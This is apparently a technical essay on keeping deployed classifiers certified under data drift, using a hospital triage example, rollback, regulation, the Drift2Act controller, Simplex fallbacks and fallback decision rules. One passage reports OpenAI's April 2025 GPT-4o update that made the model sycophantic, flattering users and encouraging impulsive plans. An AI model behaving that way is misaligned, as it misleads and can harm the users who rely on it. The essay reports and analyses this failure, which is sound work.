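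The test in *Pay Only for Disagreement* shows whether the new version is better, which a safe region or a declared scope does not. It needs few labels because two versions that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so only the cases on which they differ can contribute to the difference in error. If the versions disagree on 0.6% of patients, the new one's error rate can be at most 0.6 percentage points higher. An operator who tolerates a rise of one point therefore needs no labels once enough traffic has confirmed the disagreement rate.

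When disagreement is more common, the operator labels a random sample of the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose the hospital's two versions disagree on 60 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians review each of those 60 with probability one half. They end up reviewing 30. The new version alone is wrong on 8, the old version alone is wrong on 18, and both are wrong on 4. Each reviewed patient represents two, so the estimated change in error is 2 × (8 − 18)/1,000, a fall of 2 percentage points. The operator then judges the new version using an anytime-valid interval around such estimates.

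The hospital may use anything known beforehand to choose which patients to review, even the output of a bad judge model, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of review and the calculation corrects for unequal chances. The choice must not depend on the outcome. If the hospital reviewed patients because they had complained, for example, the estimate would be biased and the guarantee would no longer hold.

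In replays of real data with hundreds of pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates were certified at a tolerance of one point without any labels. Harmless updates where the two models disagreed too much for that needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case. Most of the pairs were small classifiers on top of fixed features, but 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the test performed only slightly worse on those.

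With stable data, the interval excluded the true difference at some point in one of 4,290 streams, far below the permitted 5%. Under drift, the researcher compared the interval with the plain running average of the true difference. The interval missed this average at some point in 6.4% of streams when the data changed smoothly and in 15.9% when they changed in sudden bursts. Neither figure contradicts the theorem, which covers a differently weighted average. But an operator would naturally assume that the interval covers the plain average, and with bursts it fails to do so in about three times as many streams as the stated 5%.

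Restarting the test every 2,000 cases lowered the miss rate to 0.01% of windows under smooth change and 6.5% of windows under bursts. Each stream had 20 windows, so the share of streams with at least one miss could be well above 6.5%. The rate per window is the relevant one for an operator who needs a single verdict about recent traffic.

The guarantee applies to the stream of cases during the audit, and it only limits how much worse the new classifier can be than the old one. If the old classifier now has an error of 11.2%, a new one certified as less than one percentage point worse could have an error of just under 12.2%. The tolerances also accumulate, so ten correctly certified updates could add almost ten points. To restore its 7% error ceiling, the hospital still has to measure the new version's error in the new regime.

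### Going back to an earlier version

If an update turns out badly, the operator can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update released on 25 April made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about a day to restore the previous version everywhere.

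*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, describes what went wrong. The update had passed its offline evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A certificate for the tested quantities would have been valid but would have missed the problem. Certifying limited change would not have helped much either, because open-ended answers vary so much even when the model stays the same.

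Withdrawal worked because OpenAI still had the old version and only three days had passed. ChatGPT's users and their requests had presumably changed little in that time, so whatever evidence supported the old version was still about as good as before.

The hospital can't rely on this, because its certificate covers the original classifier only on the original patients. If the hospital restores that classifier after the new group has arrived, the error will be 11.2% again. An old version's certificate applies again only if the old regime still holds. That may be true a few days after a bad update, or after a temporary change has fully passed, but the certificate's validity when the hospital filed it is no evidence either way.

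A rollback can also fail because the surrounding equipment has changed. Suppose the hospital has bought monitors that report oxygen saturation as a fraction and has retrained the classifier on their output. The old classifier was trained on percentages, so it would treat a healthy 0.97 as less than one percent. A rollback has to restore every condition the certificate depends on, including the input format and the thresholds, and some of that may no longer be possible.

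The hospital can prepare for a rollback by running the old version silently alongside the new one. Each labelled case then tests both versions, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on which one sorted the patient. If the old version passes a 225-case test on recent patients, the hospital has a certificate for that period before it needs to roll back. Otherwise, the hospital knows that rolling back would replace one uncertified classifier with another.

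### How regulators treat planned changes

Regulators face the same dilemma. Requiring a new approval for every update would discourage updates, but a single approval for all of them would soon mean little. The United States and the European Union both chose to approve certain changes in advance.

In the United States, a medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the device with its plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. Some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,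 2025). The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Such guidance does not create legally enforceable duties, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

Such a plan approves a procedure before anyone knows which models it will produce, so its value depends on the validation step. The hospital's supplier might propose to retrain every month and release the new model only if a fresh random sample shows with 95% confidence that its error is below 7%. But the 5% risk applies to each attempt, so if the supplier tests ten candidates whose true error is exactly 7%, each on its own sample, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A sound plan would therefore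 limit the number of attempts or divide the 5% among them. It would also limit the age of the test cases, because a test on last year's patients would miss the new group.

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as one that triages emergency patients, to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and says that a system should also count as new if its intended purpose changes. For a system that continues to learn in use, however, changes to its algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

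These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The test in the EU AI Act's guidelines for general-purpose models, such as large language models, is whether a modification could substantially change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines also give an indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that some modifications greatly change a model's behaviour and risk while using little computing power. Usama and Qadir's experiments support this, since fine-tuning on 2,000 news articles was enough to change a fifth of a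 model's decisions on unrelated questions.

Exempting changes because someone declared them in advance makes sense only if the update does what the declaration says. Usama and Qadir make this point about both the American and the European rules. Their results are a reason to ask for evidence of this, because most of the plain updates they tested changed far more decisions outside the declared scope than inside it.

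Both sets of rules mainly cover changes that a provider makes to a system. When the hospital's new patients arrive, the classifier's error rises from 4% to 11.2%, even though it is still the approved classifier and its intended purpose is still to sort emergency patients. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which might reveal the problem. But leaving the failing classifier in place would not count as a modification, while a careful retraining that lowered the error could require a new assessment if nobody had planned for it.

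## Requiring current evidence and falling back without it

An approved classifier normally stays in use until someone shows that it is failing. Monitoring can reveal a failure sooner, but the classifier still runs until an alarm sounds, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that it is working. The opposite default is to run the classifier only while a recent upper bound on its error is within the 7% limit. If the bound exceeds the limit or the evidence is too old, the classifier is uncertified, which means that no current evidence supports the guarantee. A classifier can be uncertified even if it works as well as ever.

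Suppose clinicians determine the true urgency of 200 recent patients and find that the classifier got eight of them wrong. The observed error is 4%, the same as in the original test. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(3.0/400), or 8.7 percentage points, so the 95% upper bound is 12.7%. The classifier therefore can't be certified against a 7% limit, even though it may be working properly. Even a sample of this size with no errors would fail, because the margin alone exceeds 7%. The exact binomial bound is much tighter, at 7.1%, but still just above the limit.

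The table compares the two defaults using exact 95% bounds. The first stops the classifier only if the lower bound on its error is above 7%, and the second runs it only if the upper bound is below 7%.

| Errors in 200 recent cases | Run until an alarm | Run only with current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | runs | runs |
| 8 to 20 | runs | falls back |
| 21 or more | stops | falls back |

In the middle row, the sample is compatible with a true error on either side of 7%. If the true error is still 4%, the second rule suspends a good classifier in about 55% of such checks. If it has risen to 11.2%, the first rule leaves a failing classifier in use about a third of the time, while the second almost never does. With 2,000 labels, the rules disagree only when the sample contains 121 to 159 errors, or roughly 6% to 8%, and a classifier with a true error of 4% would almost always pass. Requiring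 current evidence is therefore much more practical for an operator with a steady supply of labels.

### Drift2Act: choosing a response to drift

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) builds the second default into a controller, Drift2Act, which also chooses how to respond to a change.

Drift2Act first compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 from the start of deployment. Four of its five signals need no labels: the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of embeddings, the largest such discrepancy within any subgroup, how well a second classifier can tell old inputs from new ones, and the change in the model's average uncertainty. The fifth checks whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy, using labels that have already arrived. If concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, only this fifth signal can detect it.

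A small statistical model turns the signals into probabilities for four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift, and drift confined to a subgroup. It also uses the previous probabilities, so one noisy reading affects the diagnosis less. Lamaakal and colleagues trained it on 200 artificial drift episodes for each dataset.

The controller then requests the true labels of cases drawn at random from a window of 1,024. It requests 8 in quiet periods, 32 when a drift signal is strong or the bound comes within two points of the limit, and 64 when the bound exceeds the limit. The signals can change how many labels it requests but not which cases are chosen, because the bound requires a random sample.

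The upper bound on the error is the observed error plus a margin for sampling, and the limit in the experiments is 20%. If the bound is within the limit, the model keeps answering, and the controller may do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence, request more labels, or use test-time adaptation, which makes small updates to the model so that it becomes more confident about recent unlabelled inputs. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system abstains on selected cases and hands them to a fallback such as human review. It also restores an earlier version of the model, or retrains if it has already rolled back within the last 400 steps. At least 800 steps must pass between rounds of retraining.

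When the bound is within the limit, the controller's choice depends on the probable kind of drift. Lamaakal and colleagues used simulations to estimate how far each action lowers the error, where a score of 1 means a fall of 10 percentage points. Under covariate shift, test-time adaptation scored 0.70 and requesting labels 0.25, while under concept drift they scored 0.30 and 0.75. If the controller assigns a probability of 80% to covariate shift and 20% to concept drift, adaptation has an expected score of 0.62 and requesting labels 0.35. With the probabilities reversed, the scores are 0.38 and 0.65. The controller then subtracts a multiple of each action's cost, which is 0.05 units for a label, 0.2 for recalibration, 0.3 for abstaining, 1 for adaptation, 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for retraining.

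Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet), small photographs with artificial drift (SyntheticDrift-CIFAR) and product reviews in date order (Amazon Reviews). Each cell below gives the number of violations (steps with an error above 20%), followed by the total cost.

| Method | Tissue slides | Pictures | Artificial drift | Reviews |
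|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 / 3.2 | 63 / 4.1 | 52 / 2.6 | 41 / 3.0 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 / 58.0 | 6 / 64.0 | 4 / 52.0 | 4 / 56.0 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 / 41.5 | 14 / 45.0 | 10 / 36.0 | 9 / 38.0 |
| Abstaining when unsure | 14 / 9.8 | 27 / 12.4 | 19 / 8.6 | not tested |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 / 18.7 | 11 / 22.5 | 8 / 16.8 | 6 / 17.9 |
| Drift2Act | 0 / 24.6 | 1 / 29.8 | 0 / 21.2 | 0 / 23.5 |

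The last two rows differ only in the bound, which removed nearly all the remaining violations and raised costs by 26% to 32%. Drift2Act intervened while the error was already within the limit in only 9% to 13% of all steps, compared with about 80% for constant adaptation. However, the overall limit did not protect every group. On the pictures, accuracy in the worst group fell as low as 61%.

The reported figures are hard to reconcile. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps after a change until the error is back within the limit. A system with no violations should therefore have a recovery time of zero, but Drift2Act's was between 58 and 62 steps on the three streams where it had no violations. Constant adaptation costs one unit per step and took 74 steps to recover on the tissue slides, yet its total cost there was 58 units. The measures may use different units,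 but the definitions do not mention any.

The tables also omit the share of cases the system handed over. The error covers only the cases the system answers, so a system could avoid violations by answering very few. I would therefore treat the results as an illustration of the design, not as good evidence of how much it helps.

### What the bound in Drift2Act covers

The published margin for n labels at step t is

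margin = √( ln(π²n² / 6δₜ) / 2n ), where δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²),

and δ is the total risk of a wrong bound, 5% in the experiments. With the maximum of 64 labels, the margin is 31 percentage points at the first step and 45 at step 1,000. Both exceed the 20% limit even if the model makes no errors, so the published formula and settings would keep the system in fallback permanently. The system in the experiments did operate, so its bound must have differed from the published one or used more labels. At step 1,000 the formula requires about 370 labels if the sample contains no errors. If 10% of the sampled answers are wrong, it requires about 1,630, more than the number of cases in the window.

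The theorem covers overlapping windows, even when successive windows share nearly all their cases, because the proof only adds up the risks of a wrong bound at each step, which is valid whether or not the windows overlap. The formula for δₜ keeps the sum within 5%. The permitted risk becomes very small at later steps, as it does when the same correction is used for daily significance tests. At step 1,000 it is one in 33 million. If the group of hospitals computed a bound for every patient instead of once a day, the permitted risk would fall to one in 4.4 trillion after a year.

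The theorem's window ends with the current case, but labels arrived 50 steps late, so the algorithm's window ended 50 steps earlier. The two windows differ in 50 of their 1,024 cases, so their average errors can differ by at most 50/1,024, or 4.9 percentage points. Adding this difference to the bound would make it valid for the current window. The hospitals can't use this correction because they wait 30 days for outcomes, and a window of 1,024 patients with known outcomes therefore includes no recent patients.

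Lamaakal and colleagues argue that missing labels only widen the margin. This is true if the labeled cases are still a random sample of the window. If the system used whichever labels had arrived, it would mostly test older cases, and the bound could miss a recent rise in error. In their experiments on tissue slides, raising the label delay from 0 to 100 steps lengthened recovery from 54 to 78 steps and led to one violation. They did not test a delay longer than the window.

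Even with instant labels, a bound on the window's average error does not apply to the next patient. After the hospital's jump from 4% to 11.2%, the average over the latest 1,024 patients stays below 7% for 426 more patients. The sampling margin may push the bound above the limit sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. To make a claim about the next patient, the hospital still needs an assumption about how fast the error can rise.

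Retraining can also make the window misleading. Drift2Act may retrain on labelled cases that are still in the window, and the new model will tend to do better on those cases than on new ones.

### Switching to a verified controller

Control engineers have a different fallback method, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. An unverified controller with good performance runs the system most of the time, while a monitor tracks the system's state. If that controller is about to lead the system into danger, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that has been proven safe.

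The proof for a verified controller covers only certain starting states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a wheeled robot that follows a path and whose state consists of its distance from the path and its heading error. The verified controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring the robot back to the path. The monitor has to switch to this controller while the robot is still inside the region, because the proof does not apply outside it.

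Engineers usually know only part of this region for certain. An underestimate makes the monitor switch too early, which needlessly reduces the robot's performance, and an overestimate may make it switch too late. Jäger and colleagues reduce early switching by using several verified controllers and computing their regions in advance for different conditions. While the robot runs, the monitor puts together the region for the current conditions and may switch between the verified controllers. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. In their tests, the robot stayed safe both when they deliberately introduced faults and when the unverified controller had learned by imitation.

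Simplex is useful under drift mainly because its monitor does not have to identify why the unverified controller is failing or wait for labels. It can measure the robot's distance from the path immediately, while the hospital learns 30 days later whether a patient was urgent. Simplex therefore works best where sensors can detect danger early enough for a simple action to prevent harm.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a group that includes Sha, apply the design to self-driving cars. One layer drives with machine learning. A second detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and uses a classical algorithm whose limits engineers can work out. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least

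kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, an obstacle 30 metres away must be at least half a metre tall. The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain, so the formula also sets a maximum speed.

In the earlier version of this design, Perception Simplex, the safety layer's only response is a full stop, which can slow the car down even when the machine-learning layer has made no error. Bansal and colleagues add an intermediate step. If the proposed action breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint back and asks for another action. It stops the car only if the second proposal fails too. They prove that every action this procedure selects is safe, provided that three assumptions hold:

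- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a safe state, and from every safe state the safety layer has an action that keeps the car safe.
- The safety software operates within its stated limits.

### When the fallback has no certificate either

Drift can break these assumptions. Heavy fog scatters laser light, so k and b may no longer be correct. The fog can also impair the driving layer's cameras, so the car may need the verified fallback when the fallback's guarantee no longer holds. A full stop, which is usually safe, may be dangerous on a railway crossing or in fast traffic.

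The hospital has a similar problem. Suppose its fallback is a short rule that marks a patient as urgent if the patient has a fever, chest pain or an oxygen saturation below 85%. The rule, like the classifier, will miss patients with a virus that causes serious illness without these signs. If new monitors report oxygen saturation as a fraction, every reading will be below 85, and the rule will mark every patient as urgent. No urgent patient will then be told to wait, but the rule will be useless for deciding whom to see first, so it will be safe only if there are enough staff to see everyone promptly.

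If a change invalidates the certificates of both the classifier and its fallback, the hospital has to choose between uncertified options, but it can still have good reasons to prefer one that relies on fewer assumptions or acts less on its own. For example, having a nurse examine every patient relies less on the old relation between recorded symptoms and urgency, because the nurse may notice signs that the hospital does not record. However, this requires enough available nurses, and nobody has measured their error rate on the new group. Alternatively, the hospital could keep using the classifier but require a nurse to approve any recommendation that a patient wait. The classifier would make just as many errors, but a nurse could catch some before they caused harm.

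This second option works only if nurses really check the recommendations. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, cite research showing that people who supervise competent automated systems become slow and tend to approve outputs by reflex. They recommend tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. They also suggest inserting wrong proposals, and blocking them before they take effect, to measure how many the reviewers catch. A hospital could run this test before it needed the fallback, though the result would not cover a new group of patients.

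### What a status report should contain

People who rely on a system need to know when it is uncertified and what has taken its place. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, along with its confidence and the origin of its information. Without these reports, other software may treat an uncertain answer as a fact. For example, a program that plans hospital beds from triage results should be able to use the triage classifier's status as well as its answers.

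In a September 2026 working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose an Agent Reliability Profile, a detailed report for AI agents at financial institutions. These agents can take actions such as contacting customers or moving money. The profile contains a claim that a particular installation is reliable for stated tasks, with a stated degree of autonomy and under stated controls. It gives the source of each entry, which may be a measurement, the system's settings, a document or only the owner's word. It also lists open problems and the uses that the claim does not cover.

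Every profile has a validity interval and an invalidation list. In the two worked examples, the profile is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. The invalidation list names changes that end its validity early, such as a new model version, a new kind of permitted action or the removal of an important control. Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter option in which the profile lapses every N days unless someone confirms it with fresh information. An installation without a profile has the status "unprofiled", and the institution must correct the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

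Most entries on the suggested invalidation list are changes to the installation, so the hospital's new patients would not trigger them. The profile also defines the population the system serves, so they could be recognized as outside its scope, but only if the definition is precise enough and someone notices. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains between observations, even with monitoring.

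The validity interval of a statistical guarantee should follow from the evidence. Suppose a test gives an upper bound of 5.5% on the error rate, and the hospital assumes the rate rises by at most one percentage point a month. The bound then stays within 7% for a month and a half. This period begins when the test patients arrive, but their outcomes take 30 days, so the hospital can rely on the certificate for only about two weeks. A certificate valid for 30 days from the last test patient's arrival would expire on the day the outcomes were complete.

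On 4 July, a report for the group of hospitals might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Error below 7% across all arriving patients |
| Status | Uncertified |
| Model | Version 3, in use since 1 March |
| Evidence | 8 errors among 200 randomly chosen patients who arrived on 1–4 June |
| Bound | 7.1% for early June, at 95% confidence |
| Assumption about later patients | Error rises by at most one point a month, which gives a bound of 8.1% for today |
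| Events that end a certificate early | Model update, new monitors, or a new group above 5% of arrivals |
| Fallback | A nurse examines every patient (error rate not measured) |
| Condition for resuming | Upper bound below 6% on a fresh sample |

The report separates the measured bound from the assumption that extends it to today, so a reader who rejects the assumption can still use the measurement. It also shows that the classifier is uncertified because there is too little current evidence, not because its observed error has risen.

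METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a much shorter example. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. Its 2026 results carry the warning "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The warning marks the limit of the reliable evidence, which is the most important part of a status report, without implying that the newest models fail at longer tasks. It has no expiry date or condition for removal.

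### Recertifying a retrained model

Retraining may solve the hospital's problem, but the new model needs recertification with a fresh sample from the new regime. To get an upper bound of 7% with an observed error of 4%, Hoeffding's margin must be no more than 3 percentage points, so the number of labels must be at least

ln(20) / (2 × 0.03²) = 1,665.

At 50 labeled patients a day, the group of hospitals would need 33 days to collect the sample and another 30 for the last outcomes to arrive, about nine weeks in all. The number of labels needed depends strongly on the gap between the observed error and the limit.

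| Observed error | Labels needed with the simple bound | With the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 937 | about 130 |
| 4% | 1,665 | about 225 |
| 5% | 3,745 | about 480 |
| 6% | 14,979 | about 1,800 |

The exact bound is the better choice, but the hospitals can't count on observing an error rate of exactly 4%. Even if that is the true rate, a sample of 225 has only about a 59% chance of passing. A sample of 400 passes with up to 19 errors, which raises the chance to about 82%. It takes eight days to collect, so the result arrives after about 38 days. The hospitals should choose the sample size in advance.

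The retrained model can run during this test while the fallback makes the decisions. Random labelling must continue, or the classifier can never regain its certificate.

In some settings, the fallback prevents the collection of labels. If a lender suspends its credit model and stops making loans, it learns nothing about whether the people it turned away would have repaid. To find out, it has to lend to some applicants at random, accept the losses on those loans and wait, possibly for years, for the outcomes. Before suspending a system, an operator should therefore plan how to recertify it.

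### Why resuming should require stronger evidence

The simplest rule uses one limit to decide both when to use the model and when to abstain. Drift2Act uses the model when the bound on its error is at most 20% and abstains when the bound is higher. Its waiting periods apply to rollbacks and retraining, but not to switching between answering and abstaining, so chance variation can make the system switch back and forth when the bound stays near the limit.

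Suppose the hospitals recalculate the exact bound every day from their latest 2,000 labels. The bound is below 7% if the sample contains at most about 120 errors. If the true error is 6%, the expected number of errors is also 120, so a few more or fewer can change the classifier's status. Each change means reorganising the nurses' work, and staff may stop taking the status seriously if it changes every few days.

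The hospitals could instead suspend the classifier when the bound exceeds 7% and resume using it only when the bound falls below 6%, which requires no more than 102 errors. A classifier with a true error of 6% would make that few errors in only about one independent sample in twenty. Between the two limits, the classifier keeps its current status. If it is running, it still has a valid bound below 7%, so the gap between the limits does not weaken the guarantee.

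A minimum waiting time would also reduce switching. Jäger and colleagues discuss this for systems with several controllers, where switching too often can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. A robot may need to wait only a short time for its movements to settle. For the hospitals, a natural minimum is the time needed to collect a full sample from patients who arrived after the change.

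The evidence for resuming should also come entirely from after the change. The latest 2,000 labels cover 40 days of patients, so for weeks after the change they include earlier cases, and the average error can be low even when the current error is high. If the hospitals test the classifier several times, they have to divide the 5% risk among the attempts, as a supplier testing several candidates would.

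## When falling back is better than carrying on

When a classifier loses its certificate, the hospital can decide separately whether to tell the people who rely on it and whether to stop using it. It may report that the classifier is uncertified and keep it running, or switch to nurses and tell nobody why. The case for reporting is stronger, because a report usually takes little effort and is useful even if the hospital has nothing better to switch to.

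### Reporting a lapse

People plan their work around a stated guarantee. A ward manager who believes that the triage error is below 7% may decide that one nurse is enough to recheck every patient the classifier assigned to wait. If the error were 11.2%, she might want two. She can't make that adjustment if nobody tells her that the 7% figure is no longer supported. An outdated guarantee can leave her worse off than having none, because without one she would probably have kept more nurses in reserve.

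Reporting the change of status also lets people with different stakes respond differently. Someone who uses triage results to forecast how many beds the hospital needs tonight can tolerate a few extra errors and may ignore the change, but a doctor who uses the same results to decide whom to send home can't accept those errors. If the hospital's only response were to switch the classifier off, the forecaster would lose results that were still useful.

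The usual objection is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings stop reading them. That is a good reason not to send every change of status to every nurse's pager, but a weaker one against showing the status next to each triage result, where it interrupts nobody, and paging only the person who can order new tests or bring in staff.

### A rule for falling back

Changing behaviour needs a stronger justification, because a fallback has costs of its own. Let q be the probability that the guarantee has lapsed, which here means that the error really has risen above the certified limit. Set the loss from running a classifier whose guarantee still holds at zero, and measure the other losses from there:

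- h is the loss from carrying on after a lapse.
- f is the loss from falling back after a lapse.
- c is the cost of a needless fallback, when the guarantee still holds.

Carrying on has an expected loss of qh. Falling back has an expected loss of qf + (1 − q)c. The hospital should therefore fall back if

q(h − f) > (1 − q)c.

With h = 10, f = 2 and c = 1, this becomes 8q > 1 − q, so the threshold is q = 1/9. The hospital should fall back even though it is 88% sure that nothing is wrong, because a missed lapse costs so much more than a needless fallback. The threshold rises as the fallback gets worse:

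| Loss from fallback after a lapse (f) | Fall back if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | never |

If f exceeds h, the left side of the rule is negative, so the hospital should carry on even when a lapse is certain. A programmer can easily get this wrong by solving the rule for q, which gives a threshold of c/(h − f + c), and having the software fall back whenever q is above it. With f = 12, the threshold is −1, so the software would always fall back.

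The hospital can put its own error counts into the rule. Per 1,000 patients, the classifier makes 40 errors while the guarantee holds and 112 after the new group arrives, so h is 72 extra errors. Suppose nurses who examine every patient make 60 errors in either situation. Then f and c are both 20, and falling back reduces expected errors if q is above 20/72, or about 28%. If the change leaves the nurses so overworked that they make 120 errors, f is 80, which is more than h, so the hospital should keep the classifier.

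The hardest number to estimate is q, and the certificate's status doesn't determine it. In the example status report for 4 July, the classifier was uncertified because 8 errors among 200 patients gave an upper bound of 7.1% on the error rate. But 8 errors are more than 800 times as likely at an error rate of 4% as at 11.2%, so the rate had almost certainly not jumped to 11.2% by early June, though it could have done so since. If harmful changes come once every two years on average, the chance of one in the following month is about 4%, well below 1/9. On these figures the hospital should carry on, and q would pass 1/9 only after nearly three months without new evidence.

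A policy of running the classifier only while it has a current bound would have stopped it immediately. That policy makes sense if h is very large, or if nobody can defend an estimate of how often harmful changes occur. The two-year figure used here is a guess. The test is also much weaker evidence against small changes. Eight errors are only about eight times as likely at an error rate of 4% as at 7.5%, although a rise to 7.5% would also do less harm.

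An alarm often raises q enough to justify falling back, even when most alarms are false. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the guarantee has lapsed, and the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of lapses and 5% of other cases. After an alarm, q is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. This is above a threshold of 1/9, so falling back is right, but three in four alarms will be false and staff may start to ignore them. If a quick second check dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, three quarters of the alarms that reached staff would be real. But the hospital would miss a tenth of the lapses that the monitor had caught, and respond later to the rest.

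### A sepsis model in the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software. In their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the shutdown to spurious alerts caused by the change in patients during the pandemic. They write that this change fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make it concept drift. The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI, whose chair co-wrote the letter, made the decision.

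*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that a hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 admission, after nurses reported too many of them. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of patients fell from 10,159 three weeks before the first case to 6,634 three weeks after it, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

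Part of that rise could have happened without any fault in the model, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the patients whose operations were cancelled would have triggered an alert, the total would have stayed at 953 alerts a day and the share would have risen only to 14%. The 410 alerts a day above that total came from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't separate the two.

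Michigan therefore acted without a measurement showing that the model had become less accurate, and by the rule it was probably still right to do so. The loss from carrying on was high whether or not the alerts were correct, because nurses had to respond to them during the worst weeks of the first wave. Karandeep Singh, an author of both papers, points out in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

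The hospital probably lost little by switching the model off, even if it didn't need to. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 Michigan patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which was not published until June 2021. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already flagged. The records came from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic can't explain these results.

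The nurses' complaints exposed the problem faster than most statistical monitors would have, and they required no labels. But complaints like these only expose excess alerts. If the model had stopped warning about sepsis, the nurses would have seen nothing to complain about. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians watch for disagreement between the model and their own judgement, which could catch some of these failures. They also want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell people what came of the concerns they reported.

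Other users of the model might not have heard about Michigan's experience. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the model since 2017, and that no rule required central reporting when faulty AI harmed a patient's care. With a shared register of suspensions, the others would have known to check their own alerts, and each could still have decided whether to switch the model off.

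### When every car needs help at once

Michigan's fallback reduced the work of busy staff, but many fallbacks increase it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no power at one point, and describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

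Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, but sometimes ask the company for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution, and says they had worked well in smaller outages. As the blackout went on, it suspended the service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The service was running normally again by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

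Waymo gives no figures for requests or waiting times, but a hypothetical example shows how a backlog builds. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If an outage raises requests to 20 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to make a request will wait half an hour for an answer.

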